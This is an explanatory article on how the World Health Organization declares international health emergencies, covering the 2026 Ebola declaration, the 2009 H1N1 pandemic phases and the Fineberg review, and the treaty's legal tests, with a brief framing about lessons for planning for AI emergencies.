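# Emergency declarations at the World Health Organization and their lessons for AI

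## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) over an outbreak or other health event that threatens more than one country. WHO has declared nine since 2009: three over Ebola, two over mpox, and one each over influenza, polio, Zika and COVID-19. The power comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that governments revised in 2005 and amended in 2024. WHO also kept a separate scale of numbered pandemic phases for influenza alone, and in 2009 it used both systems for the same virus.

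WHO, founded in 1948, is the United Nations agency for public health. It has headquarters in Geneva and six regional offices, and it answers to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of its member states. Only its head, the Director-General, can legally declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General on that decision and on what states should do about the event.

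### Duties without penalties

The Regulations are binding law, and in 2020 they applied to 196 states, including all 194 WHO members at the time. Each state must be able to detect an outbreak, report it to WHO quickly and answer WHO's questions about it. The full amended text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a circular letter to governments, contains no fines or sanctions for a state that fails in these duties. The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

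WHO's own instructions are weaker still. It tells states how to respond to an emergency through temporary recommendations, which the treaty defines as "non-binding advice". A government may go further than WHO recommends, for instance by turning travellers back at the border, if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would give the same protection. If the measure holds up people or goods for more than 24 hours, the government must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain the health reason. WHO can then only ask it to reconsider. Two states that disagree over such a measure are expected to negotiate, and they have to go to arbitration only if both have agreed to it. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the World Health Assembly. The 2024 amendments added a committee of all the states to help with implementation and required it to work in a "non-punitive" manner.

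Some governments worried that the amendments would give WHO authority over them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, the US State Department said in June 2024 that the amendments fully respected the sovereignty of individual states. The text appears to support this, since states keep the right to make their own health laws and WHO cannot close or open a border by declaring an emergency.

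### From a short list of diseases to any event

The first version of the Regulations, from 1969, covered six diseases, and by 1981 amendments had cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from WHO's regional office for the Americas. In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a thorough revision. Travel and trade had grown, and new diseases such as Ebola had appeared that the old rules did little to address. WHO also depended on official reports from the country concerned and had no formal procedure for coordinating an international response.

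Work on the revision was slow until severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002. SARS was caused by a previously unknown coronavirus that was not on the Regulations' list of reportable diseases, so China had no duty under the Regulations to report it. WHO heard about the outbreak through unofficial channels before the Chinese government first reported it officially in February 2003. By the summer, the disease had infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries and territories and killed nearly 800 of them. WHO had issued global alerts and advised travellers to avoid affected cities, but it had no clear legal procedure for raising an alarm.

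Governments adopted the new International Health Regulations in 2005, and they came into force on 15 June 2007. Instead of listing specific diseases, the Regulations cover any event that may become an international emergency, whatever its origin, so a chemical or radioactive release can qualify as well as a virus. They also allow WHO to act on reports from sources other than governments, and the Director-General to formally declare an international emergency.

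The treaty's stated purpose is for states and WHO to control the international spread of disease without unnecessary interference with traffic and trade. The tension between these two aims recurs in nearly every dispute about a declaration. A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and export orders within days, long before it receives any help. The drafters of 2005 knew this, and they designed much of the procedure to get early reports from governments that have reasons to keep quiet.

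### One outbreak along the chain

Within six months, the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda went through every step of the procedure except the last. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind earlier, larger Ebola epidemics, and there was no approved vaccine or drug against it.

The process starts locally. Clinics and community health workers have to notice more illness or death than is usual for the place and season and report it, and national authorities should assess urgent reports within 48 hours. In Ituri, a province in Congo's conflict-ridden north-east, the signal was unusual clusters of deaths across several health zones. At least four health workers had also died, which suggested that the virus was spreading inside clinics. Eight of 13 early samples tested positive, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused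 by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement in which the Director-General later declared the emergency.

After assessing an event, a state that finds it may amount to a PHEIC has 24 hours to notify WHO, through a national office that must be reachable at all times. Officials decide using a checklist of four questions: whether the impact on health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the state must report the event. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must report even a single case.

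A state that notifies WHO is telling it that there may be a problem, and most notifications do not lead to a declaration. Some popular accounts call the few diseases that states must always report "automatic" PHEICs, but only the duty to report them is automatic.

WHO then assesses the event. It can start from a report by a doctor, a newspaper or another state without waiting for the government, but it must ask the country concerned to verify the report. The country has 24 hours to reply and send what information it has. WHO must also offer to help judge the danger. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states. Before the 2024 amendments, the word was "may". WHO normally does not make a country's report generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration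 of a PHEIC, presumably so that governments will report early without fearing publicity.

WHO assessed the outbreak quickly in May 2026. Uganda reported two confirmed cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May, in people who had travelled from Congo and had no apparent link to each other. Because the disease is rare, two unconnected cases suggested to WHO that many more people in Congo had it. As of 16 May, WHO had counted eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, and it thought the true outbreak could be much larger.

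On 17 May the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, consulted both governments and determined that the outbreak was a PHEIC. The legal test, covered in its own section below, is roughly that the event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. In his statement, Tedros acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus and where. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, but a second test came back negative within hours and WHO corrected the text the same day.

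The Emergency Committee normally meets before the Director-General declares a PHEIC. He picks its members from a standing roster of experts to suit the event. The affected states present their views, and the committee advises on whether a PHEIC exists, but the Director-General decides and need not follow the advice. In 2026 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening the committee, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. The committee met two days later, on 19 May, and rated the risk as high within the two countries and their region and low globally.

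WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) describes a committee meeting on mpox, held over Zoom on a February afternoon and scheduled for five hours. Fourteen of the 16 members took part. A WHO lawyer explained their mandate, an ethics officer went through the rules on declaring interests, and officials from several countries had been invited to present their views. The members unanimously advised that the emergency should continue, and two days later the Director-General issued new recommendations.

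Temporary recommendations are the part of a declaration that governments can act on. The Director-General must issue them once he has determined that a PHEIC exists, after hearing the committee. For Ebola, he published provisional advice with the declaration on 17 May, and the formal recommendations followed on 22 May in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The provisional advice to Congo and Uganda included screening departing travellers for fever and keeping people who had been in contact with a patient from travelling abroad until 21 days after exposure. The advice to all countries that did not border them was to keep their borders open and not restrict travel or trade.

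The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so each emergency is reviewed regularly. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the Ebola committee met again on 18 August, thirteen weeks after its first meeting. It met a third time on 17 November, and on 25 November Tedros revised the recommendations and confirmed that the outbreak was still a PHEIC, according to RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026). Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* cites WHO figures of more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths by then, six months into the epidemic. The declaration, made when only ten cases had been confirmed, was clearly justified, but it did not contain the virus.

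A PHEIC ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, finds that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected state can also propose ending it. Temporary recommendations are supposed to end no later than the second World Health Assembly after the declaration they belong to, but this limit is hard to reconcile with practice. WHO declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, and it extended the recommendations for another three months from 21 August 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026).

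### Phase, PHEIC and "pandemic"

Much of the argument about WHO's past decisions has confused pandemic phases with PHEICs. A pandemic phase is a stage in WHO's influenza plans that describes how a new influenza virus is spreading, so that health ministries know which part of their own plans to put into effect. Phases apply only to influenza and have no basis in the Regulations. When WHO declared its first PHEIC in April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus, the phase was 3 on a scale that went up to 6. It reached 6 in June, several weeks after the declaration.

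A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a legal status. It can apply to any disease, and to some events that are not diseases in the usual sense, and it does not depend on how many countries have cases. The outbreak can be regional, as with Ebola in 2026, as long as it puts other states at risk.

WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC, the highest alarm it had at the time, on 30 January 2020. Many people remember 11 March, almost six weeks later, as the day WHO sounded the alarm, because that was when Tedros called the disease a pandemic. In ordinary speech, a pandemic is a disease that has spread across much of the world. The word had no legal effect, because the Regulations contained no such category at the time.

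The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations made "pandemic" a legal term by creating the pandemic emergency, a level above the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It applies to communicable diseases that spread widely, threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies or economies. The Director-General considered declaring one for Ebola in May 2026 but found that the outbreak did not qualify.

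### The nine declarations

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In force (extended August 2026) |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika and associated birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
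| Mpox, worldwide | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, centred on Congo | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force (November 2026) |

The list of declared emergencies is a poor guide to which outbreaks did the most harm. Polio has been an emergency for more than twelve years, although Daily Pakistan reported only four cases of wild poliovirus in Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2026 up to the August review. WHO maintains the emergency because the virus still crosses the border between the two countries and could undo a decades-long eradication effort. Cholera in Haiti killed thousands of people after 2010, but it is not on the list, and WHO never convened a committee on it. The list also omits Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a relative of SARS that reached more than 24 countries.

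Disputes over these decisions keep raising two questions. The first is what evidence should be enough to raise an alarm, since waiting for better evidence delays the response and a false alarm wastes money and damages trust. The second is who should raise it, since the people with the best information often have the most to lose. People who plan for emergencies caused by AI systems study WHO because it has repeatedly had to answer both questions in public, on incomplete evidence, about dangers that cross borders. No treaty yet defines an AI emergency or designates anyone to declare one, so those choices are still open.

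## The influenza pandemic phases and their use in 2009

WHO published its first plan for an influenza pandemic in 1999 and has since replaced it three times, changing the phases each time. In April 2009, a new virus appeared in North America just as WHO was finishing the third plan. WHO raised the phase from 3 to 6, the highest, in under seven weeks, but the virus then did much less damage than planners had feared. By 2010, critics were accusing WHO of rewriting the definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one.

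The most detailed account of these events is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). WHO commissioned it from a committee of outside experts, and it became known as the Fineberg review after the committee's chair, the American health-policy scholar Harvey Fineberg.

### Four versions of the scheme

| Plan | Before a pandemic | Start of the pandemic stage | Role of severity |
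|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Phase 0, with three levels of preparedness | A new subtype causes several outbreaks in at least one country and spreads to others (phase 1), then to multiple regions (phase 2) | The pattern of disease must indicate that serious illness and death are likely in at least one part of the population |
| 2005 | Phases 1–2: possible threats in animals. Phases 3–5: a new subtype infects people, with at most localised spread between them | Phase 6: increased and sustained transmission in the general population | One of several factors that officials may weigh in telling phases 3, 4 and 5 apart |
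| April 2009 | Phases 1–3: a virus in animals, then sporadic human cases or small clusters. Phase 4: verified spread between people that can sustain community-level outbreaks. Phase 5: such outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Phase 6: sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one more country, in a different WHO region | None in setting the phase; WHO assesses severity separately |
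| 2013 (final version 2017) | Interpandemic: the time between pandemics. Alert: a new subtype has infected people | Pandemic: global spread of the new subtype. A transition phase follows | Part of the global risk assessment; each country bases its response on its own assessment |

Subtypes of influenza A, such as H5N1 and H1N1, are named after two proteins on the surface of the virus. When people have never been exposed to those proteins, most have no immunity, so all the plans treat a new subtype as a warning sign.

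The phase numbers changed meaning between the 1999 and 2005 plans. A comparison by HPSC, Ireland's centre for monitoring infectious disease, shows that a pandemic began at phase 1 under the 1999 plan and at phase 6 under the 2005 plan.

### Why WHO kept revising the phases

The 1999 plan came two years after the avian influenza virus H5N1 first infected people, in Hong Kong, where it killed six of 18 known patients. WHO wanted to be able to raise preparedness in steps. Margaret Chan, who was Director-General in 2009, told Fineberg's committee that the steps were supposed to avoid "undue public alarm" but had done the opposite (Doshi, 2011, *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*).

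From late 2003, H5N1 spread among millions of wild and domestic birds. It rarely infected people, but about 60% of patients with confirmed infections died. The 1999 plan had put this whole period of threat into phase 0. The 2005 plan divided it into five phases and placed more emphasis on containing or delaying a virus in the early phases. By May 2007, nearly every WHO member state had a national plan that drew on the 2005 plan.

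One weakness of the 2005 plan was that officials had to use judgement to tell phases 3, 4 and 5 apart. They could consider how fast the virus was spreading, where it was, how ill it made people and whether it had acquired genes from human influenza viruses. The plan gave none of these factors a fixed weight, so two careful officials could choose different phases for the same outbreak.

For the April 2009 plan, WHO wanted observable criteria. Phase 4 now required verified spread between people, and phases 5 and 6 depended on how many countries and regions had community-level outbreaks. Phase 4 was also the point at which WHO and the affected country would consider trying to stop a pandemic at its source. Two modelling studies had suggested in 2005 that this might work if health workers found the first outbreak early and used antiviral drugs, quarantine and movement controls around it, though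 they would have three weeks at most. WHO obtained a donated stockpile of three million courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir for such an operation.

In the new guidance, WHO (2009) also attributed the update to experience with H5N1, the results of preparedness exercises and the entry into force of the International Health Regulations in 2007. WHO kept the number of phases at six because governments had already built their plans around them. The organization worked on the text for 17 months and put a draft online for public comment in October and November 2008, months before anyone detected the new virus.

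The guidance's chapter *The WHO pandemic phases* describes the phases as a guide to action, not a forecast. At phases 5 and 6, an affected country would activate its national plan, and countries without cases would prepare to do the same.

### From phase 3 to phase 6

In February and March 2009, Mexican health officials detected small outbreaks of influenza-like illness around the country and took them for the end of a rather busy influenza season. By 6 April, 444 of about 2,600 people in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in Veracruz, had fallen ill. Staff at WHO's regional office for the Americas noticed local news reports of the outbreak and asked Mexico about them. On 12 April, Mexico confirmed the outbreak and reported that it might be a PHEIC. Meanwhile, a US government laboratory had found an unfamiliar influenza virus in samples from two children in southern California, both of whom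 had recovered. On 23 April, tests in Canada and the United States showed that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical.

The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 25 April, by telephone. As of the day before, Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, including 59 deaths, though most of the cases were unconfirmed. The United States had seven confirmed cases. The committee advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Chan declared one the same day. The committee also advised her to leave the pandemic phase at 3. The world was already at phase 3 because of H5N1 (Medical Xpress, 2009).

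The two decisions were consistent because phase 4 had its own test, which was verified spread between people that could sustain outbreaks in the community. The committee wanted more detailed information about the virus, its spread and the illness it caused before giving further advice. WHO posted the guidance with the new criteria on its website that same day, the committee's first day of work.

Two days later, laboratories had also confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom. On 27 April the committee agreed to advise phase 4, although its evidence was still incomplete, and advised that containment was no longer possible. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official responsible for health security, told reporters that the virus had already spread too widely, and WHO advised countries to focus on limiting the harm. WHO had designed phase 4 for containment, but it gave up on containment the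 same day it reached that phase. Chan said that a pandemic was not inevitable and that WHO might still go back to phase 3.

By 29 April there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, and an infant in Texas had become the first person known to have died from the virus outside Mexico. Chan held a teleconference with the Emergency Committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. They agreed that the outbreak had technically reached phase 5, because the virus was spreading from person to person in two countries in one WHO region. She announced the move to phase 5 that evening, after WHO had informed the other members. Fineberg's committee later criticised her for consulting only part of the Emergency Committee at such a critical point.

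The guidance described phase 5 in two ways. Its table of phases required sustained community-level outbreaks in two countries, while the text of the chapter on phases mentioned only human-to-human spread into two countries. Chan and the three officers appear to have applied the second condition, which is easier to meet. WHO had tried to make the criteria observable, but people still had to judge whether the evidence met them.

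The move to phase 6 took six weeks. When the World Health Assembly opened on 18 May, the United States had 5,123 confirmed cases and Mexico had 3,103. Outside the Americas, Japan had 129, Spain 103 and the United Kingdom 102. Phase 6 required only one more country, in a region other than the Americas, to have sustained community-level outbreaks. The case counts alone could not show whether this had happened, because many of the cases might have been travellers and their close contacts.

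At the Assembly, several countries made "quite an impassioned plea" to hold off until there was good evidence of sustained transmission in other countries, according to John Mackenzie, the Australian professor of tropical infectious diseases who chaired the Emergency Committee. He did not name them in the testimony quoted in the Fineberg review. Mackenzie added that phase 6 had "a number of ramifications" and that the committee wanted to be absolutely certain before taking that step. Doshi notes that WHO also worried that declaring phase 6 might cause unnecessary panic.

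By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases, and the virus was spreading in South America and Australia. On 11 June the Emergency Committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Chan announced that the world was at the start of an influenza pandemic.

Fineberg's committee later asked the Emergency Committee's members for their views, and eight of the 15 replied, along with one adviser. Some thought WHO had delayed phase 6 too long, and none thought it had been premature. None had noticed any pressure from third parties. They were judging their own work, and nearly half the members did not answer. Still, the pressure Mackenzie described in May came from governments and was against declaring a pandemic, while the critics of 2010 suspected WHO of having been too eager.

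### A scale of spread

Phase 6 required the virus to establish itself in a second region. A new virus that caused nothing worse than a cold could therefore have reached a higher phase than a much deadlier one that stayed in one region. Doshi contrasts the phases with the five categories of hurricane, where a higher number means a more destructive storm. The comparison helps explain why so many people misread the phases. Two days before the declaration, Fukuda told reporters that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not more serious illness. He acknowledged that people would naturally expect their concern to rise with the number.

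The 2009 plan left severity to a separate assessment on a three-point scale: mild, intermediate or severe. WHO found this very hard to do. On 28 April its staff concluded that they had too little data for a global assessment. In teleconferences over the following week, Mexico described a severe and fast-spreading disease, while Canada and the United States reported sporadic, mild cases. On 29 May WHO published a framework with three parts: the characteristics of the virus, the vulnerability of the population and the capacity of the country to respond. According to Doshi, before declaring phase 6 WHO also briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases, but then decided it would be too complex.

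Severity was hard to judge partly because the usual measures also reflected how each country ran its health system. Mexico and some other countries admitted every early patient to hospital to stop the virus from spreading, which made the disease look more severe. Countries with few hospital beds reported fewer admissions, and the number of patients on ventilators depended on how many ventilators were available.

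On 11 June, Chan called the pandemic "moderate". WHO chose this description because most patients recovered without medical care, the overall level of severe illness seemed similar to that of an ordinary influenza season, and most hospitals were coping. WHO had never defined the word, and it used such terms both for individual patients' illness and for the pandemic as a whole. Fineberg's committee thought this made the confusion worse.

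People had good reasons at the time to fear a more serious pandemic. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August 2009 a council of scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the number of deaths that researchers later estimated.

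By August 2010 there were about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths worldwide, compared with an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 deaths from seasonal influenza in a normal year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts only people who tested positive. Many people died without a test, so the true number could be much higher. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, but it was more dangerous to younger people than seasonal influenza. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, and the risk of death was seven times that of a typical season for children and 12 times for working-age adults.

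### What depended on the number

Before the pandemic, WHO reviewed 119 national plans and found that 68% followed the phases of its 2005 plan. Only about half of countries had set their own triggers for starting a national response, and only 8% had tested their plans in an exercise. Many governments therefore had a plan based on WHO's phases but no separate way of deciding when to start it.

Some countries without a single case began to act because the global phase had gone up. Countries that the virus reached early tended to find the phase changes late, while those it reached later found them premature. The United Kingdom activated its plan before phase 5, by the time tests confirmed its first cases on 27 April. WHO itself used phase 5 as a signal to act, and immediately began sending antiviral drugs from its stockpile to Mexico and 71 low-income countries.

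The pandemic declaration became most contentious for its link to vaccine contracts. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, said that the declaration "triggered costly pre-established vaccine contracts around the world". It also cited an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines. By June 2010 France and the United Kingdom were trying to get out of their contracts and selling unused vaccine to other countries.

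If contracts did work this way, the move from phase 5 to phase 6 committed governments to large purchases based only on where the virus was spreading. It is less clear how many contracts had such a clause, and in which countries. Wealthy countries certainly had advance purchase agreements, which limited how many doses manufacturers could reserve for United Nations agencies.

Work on the vaccine began before phase 6. Chan first discussed production with manufacturers on 29 April, and the first candidate virus for making a vaccine was ready on 27 May. The Emergency Committee had no authority over production. Manufacturers and their main customers decided when to switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine. But governments had to place their orders in mid-2009, while the severity of the virus was still uncertain.

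### The phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths"

From early 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness opened with a description of an influenza pandemic, in which a new virus appears, people have no immunity to it, and several epidemics break out around the world "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO removed the reference to deaths and illness without noting the change. The next day it added that pandemics could be mild or severe.

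In June 2010 a committee of the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, approved a report on the handling of the pandemic. The report cited the altered page as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe. It also criticised WHO for keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. The parliamentarians believed the response had wasted public money, according to *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

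*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that key scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance, and that WHO had never publicly disclosed these conflicts of interest. It also quoted the German risk communication expert and psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who objected that WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of two billion likely cases and had not told the public how uncertain the estimate was.

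Chan replied in a letter on 8 June 2010: "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). WHO said of the altered page that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition of a pandemic, and that the criteria for declaring one were clear and hard to bend. It called the text a document that had been on its website "for some months". But one of its communications officers admitted that WHO had confused descriptions with definitions.

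Doshi thought both sides were partly right. He found no formal definition of pandemic influenza in the plans of 1999, 2005 or 2009, so there was none to change. The plans defined phases, and WHO had applied the definition of phase 6. The description on the website played no part in that decision. But Doshi also corrected WHO's account, since the description had been at the top of the page for more than six years and matched how WHO had long described pandemics in its own documents. In a 2005 document, WHO had written that "large numbers of deaths will occur".

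The timing also counts against the Council of Europe's charge. WHO published the phase 6 criteria on 25 April, nine days before it edited the page, and they already had no severity condition, so restoring the old phrase would not have changed them.

A stronger objection, in an argument Doshi cites, is that the 2009 virus would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the 2005 plan, because that plan required a new subtype and H1N1 viruses were already circulating among people every winter. The 2009 plan also accepted a "reassortant", a virus that forms when different influenza viruses infect the same animal and exchange genes, and the new virus had arisen this way in pigs. If the argument is right, the revision did make it possible to declare this pandemic. But the argument depends on a strict reading of "new subtype", and even the Fineberg review uses that term for the 2009 virus in places.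 WHO had also been working on the revision since 2007, so there is little reason to think that it had this virus in mind.

By June 2010, mainstream commentators were taking seriously the allegation that WHO had invented a pandemic to enrich drug companies. The risk-communication consultant Sandman (2010) called the allegation absurd, but he held WHO partly responsible for its loss of credibility because it had not acknowledged how mild the pandemic was or that it had changed some of its definitions and descriptions.

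### What the Fineberg review found

Chan herself had proposed the review, and WHO's Executive Board agreed to it in January 2010. WHO staff supported the committee's work, which is a reason for some caution about its independence. But the committee held its hearings in public, had full access to WHO's internal documents, and took evidence from prominent critics, including the editor of the *BMJ* and Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament who represented the Council of Europe.

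The committee reached three main conclusions. First, the International Health Regulations had made the world better prepared, but many countries were not on course to build the surveillance and response systems the treaty required. Second, WHO had performed well in many ways but had shown some shortcomings, and the committee "found no evidence of malfeasance". Third, the world was still ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

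Fineberg's committee mostly sided with WHO on the disputed definition. It found that none of the three plans had made severity an explicit requirement for a pandemic, so WHO could reasonably claim that it had not changed the definition. This reading somewhat understates the role of severity in the 1999 plan, under which WHO would declare a pandemic once the disease pattern pointed to serious illness and death. The committee did acknowledge that the earlier plans had mentioned severity and that only the 2009 plan had clearly separated it from spread. It also criticized WHO for changing the text of the web page without notice or explanation, which had "invited suspicion of a surreptitious shift in definition", and said that WHO's reluctance to admit its part in the confusion had made matters worse.

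The committee also rejected some of the criticism as hindsight. In its view, WHO should be judged on what it knew at the time, and in the spring of 2009 many experts inside and outside WHO expected a more severe pandemic than the one that came. That is a fair defence of the decisions in April and June, but it is less convincing for the following months, when data on severity were accumulating and WHO still had no consistent way to describe severity.

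The reviewers concluded that WHO lacked adequate procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared potential conflicts, and WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone. It published these declarations only when it announced the end of the pandemic in August 2010. The reviewers' finding supports part of what Cohen and Carter had reported, but it does not show that anyone made a decision for money.

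The committee found the phases needlessly complex because there were more phases than different actions for governments to take. Governments had used the phases to plan ahead, describe the global situation and trigger action, and the committee recommended separating these uses. It wanted a simpler scale and better ways of measuring severity, but saw no need to make severity part of the definition of a pandemic.

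Doshi disagreed on this last point. Governments have separate plans for pandemics because they expect a pandemic to need a different response from seasonal influenza. If the word "pandemic" implies nothing about severity, he argued, the reason for having those plans disappears. The argument is strong as long as the label triggers the plans, but it is much weaker if governments decide what to do by some other means, which is the approach WHO took.

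### The phases after 2013

WHO's interim guidance of 2013 and final version of 2017 replaced the six numbered phases with four named ones. The guidance describes the global phases as "clearly uncoupled" from decisions and actions in individual countries, in a passage reproduced in *Pandemic (influenza)*, a reference page from ASSET, a European project on science and society. In a Q&A, WHO (2013) attributed the change to the lessons of 2009. It explained that a global phase is an "average" of the situation in all countries, and that during the alert phase one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing.

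WHO also restored severity to the phases, which now take account of the disease that the virus causes as well as its spread. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* recommends that national plans cover several scenarios and that governments scale their response to the severity they find, at different times in different parts of a country if necessary. The same page defines the alert phase by the appearance of a new subtype in people. Read strictly, this definition again raises the question of whether the 2009 virus would have qualified.

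Under this scheme, a contract or national plan that starts automatically when WHO changes the phase goes against WHO's advice. But governments also have more to do, because each has to assess the risk for itself. Shortly before the Fineberg review came out, WHO asked countries about their progress. Of 194 countries, 128 replied, and as few as 10% of those reported that they had fully established the capacities that the Regulations require for detecting, assessing and responding to an outbreak.

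## The legal test for an international health emergency

The International Health Regulations contain two tests for an outbreak. Governments use the test in Annex 2 of the treaty to decide whether they must notify WHO. The Director-General uses the test in Articles 1 and 12 to decide whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Even specialists confuse the two tests. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (2026), an article on African health security, mistakenly uses the notification rule about two positive answers to define a PHEIC.

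### When a government must notify WHO

Annex 2 lists four diseases for which officials must notify WHO of even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. A longer list includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and the haemorrhagic fevers Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. Officials must answer the annex's four questions about every event involving these diseases, but they only have to notify WHO if the answers require it. A single case of Ebola is therefore not automatically notifiable, although the answers would nearly always make it so.

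The same questions apply to any other event of potential international concern, even if its cause is unknown. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe acute respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause", a description that fits the first reports of COVID-19.

The annex's four main questions cover serious impact, unusual or unexpected events, international spread, and travel or trade restrictions. Under them are 11 narrower questions, and a yes to any of these counts as a yes to the main question it falls under. A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the main questions.

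Suppose a hospital in a port city admits six people with severe pneumonia in ten days, and two die. Tests for influenza and the other common causes are negative. A nurse who treated the patients falls ill, and the first patient works on an international ferry.

The answer to the first question is yes even if six cases is not a high number for a large city in winter, because the annex gives illness among health staff as an example of high potential impact. The second answer is also yes, because the unknown cause makes the event unusual, and the government must now notify WHO. The other two answers would probably be yes as well, because the ferry worker had recently travelled abroad and SARS, a similar event, had led to travel restrictions. Even a call from a foreign reporter could be enough for a yes to the last question, because the annex counts requests for information from "foreign officials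 or international media".

If the laboratory then found ordinary seasonal influenza in every sample, the official might answer yes only to the question about serious impact. Under the annex, the official would then wait to notify and reassess when more information arrived. If the laboratory found SARS, even one patient would require notification.

The government has up to 48 hours to assess the report and then 24 hours to notify WHO, so it can follow the rules and do so as late as three days after the report reached the capital. The treaty sets no deadline in hours for the hospital to notice the cluster. Officials who have too little information to answer the questions should still keep WHO informed. Another country that finds an exported case should tell WHO within 24 hours if it can.

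The annex does not give figures for "significant" or "large", and its examples are not binding. *Global Public Health Security* (2007), an article on the revised rules, acknowledged that each question requires some judgement. WHO therefore wrote guidance for national officials with worked case scenarios, which experts and users reviewed in Geneva in October 2008, according to PAHO. An official who is unsure has a fairly good reason to notify, because notifications are normally confidential and do not commit anyone to a declaration.

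### When the Director-General can declare an emergency

Article 1 defines a PHEIC as an "extraordinary event" that meets two conditions. It must pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and it must "potentially require a coordinated international response". The treaty never defines "extraordinary". The definition omits the word "serious", so a disease that is mild in most people can qualify.

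Most of the other terms concern what might happen. A public health risk is the "likelihood" of an event that may harm people's health, and an event can be any occurrence that creates "a potential for disease". Read literally, these definitions would allow the Director-General to declare a PHEIC before anyone had fallen ill, for instance after a laboratory lost a dangerous virus. However, all nine declarations came after people were already sick.

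Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected states
- the Annex 2 questions
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

WHO's amended text does not rank these factors or explain how each should affect the decision. It defines scientific evidence as information that provides "a level of proof" based on accepted methods, but does not specify what level.

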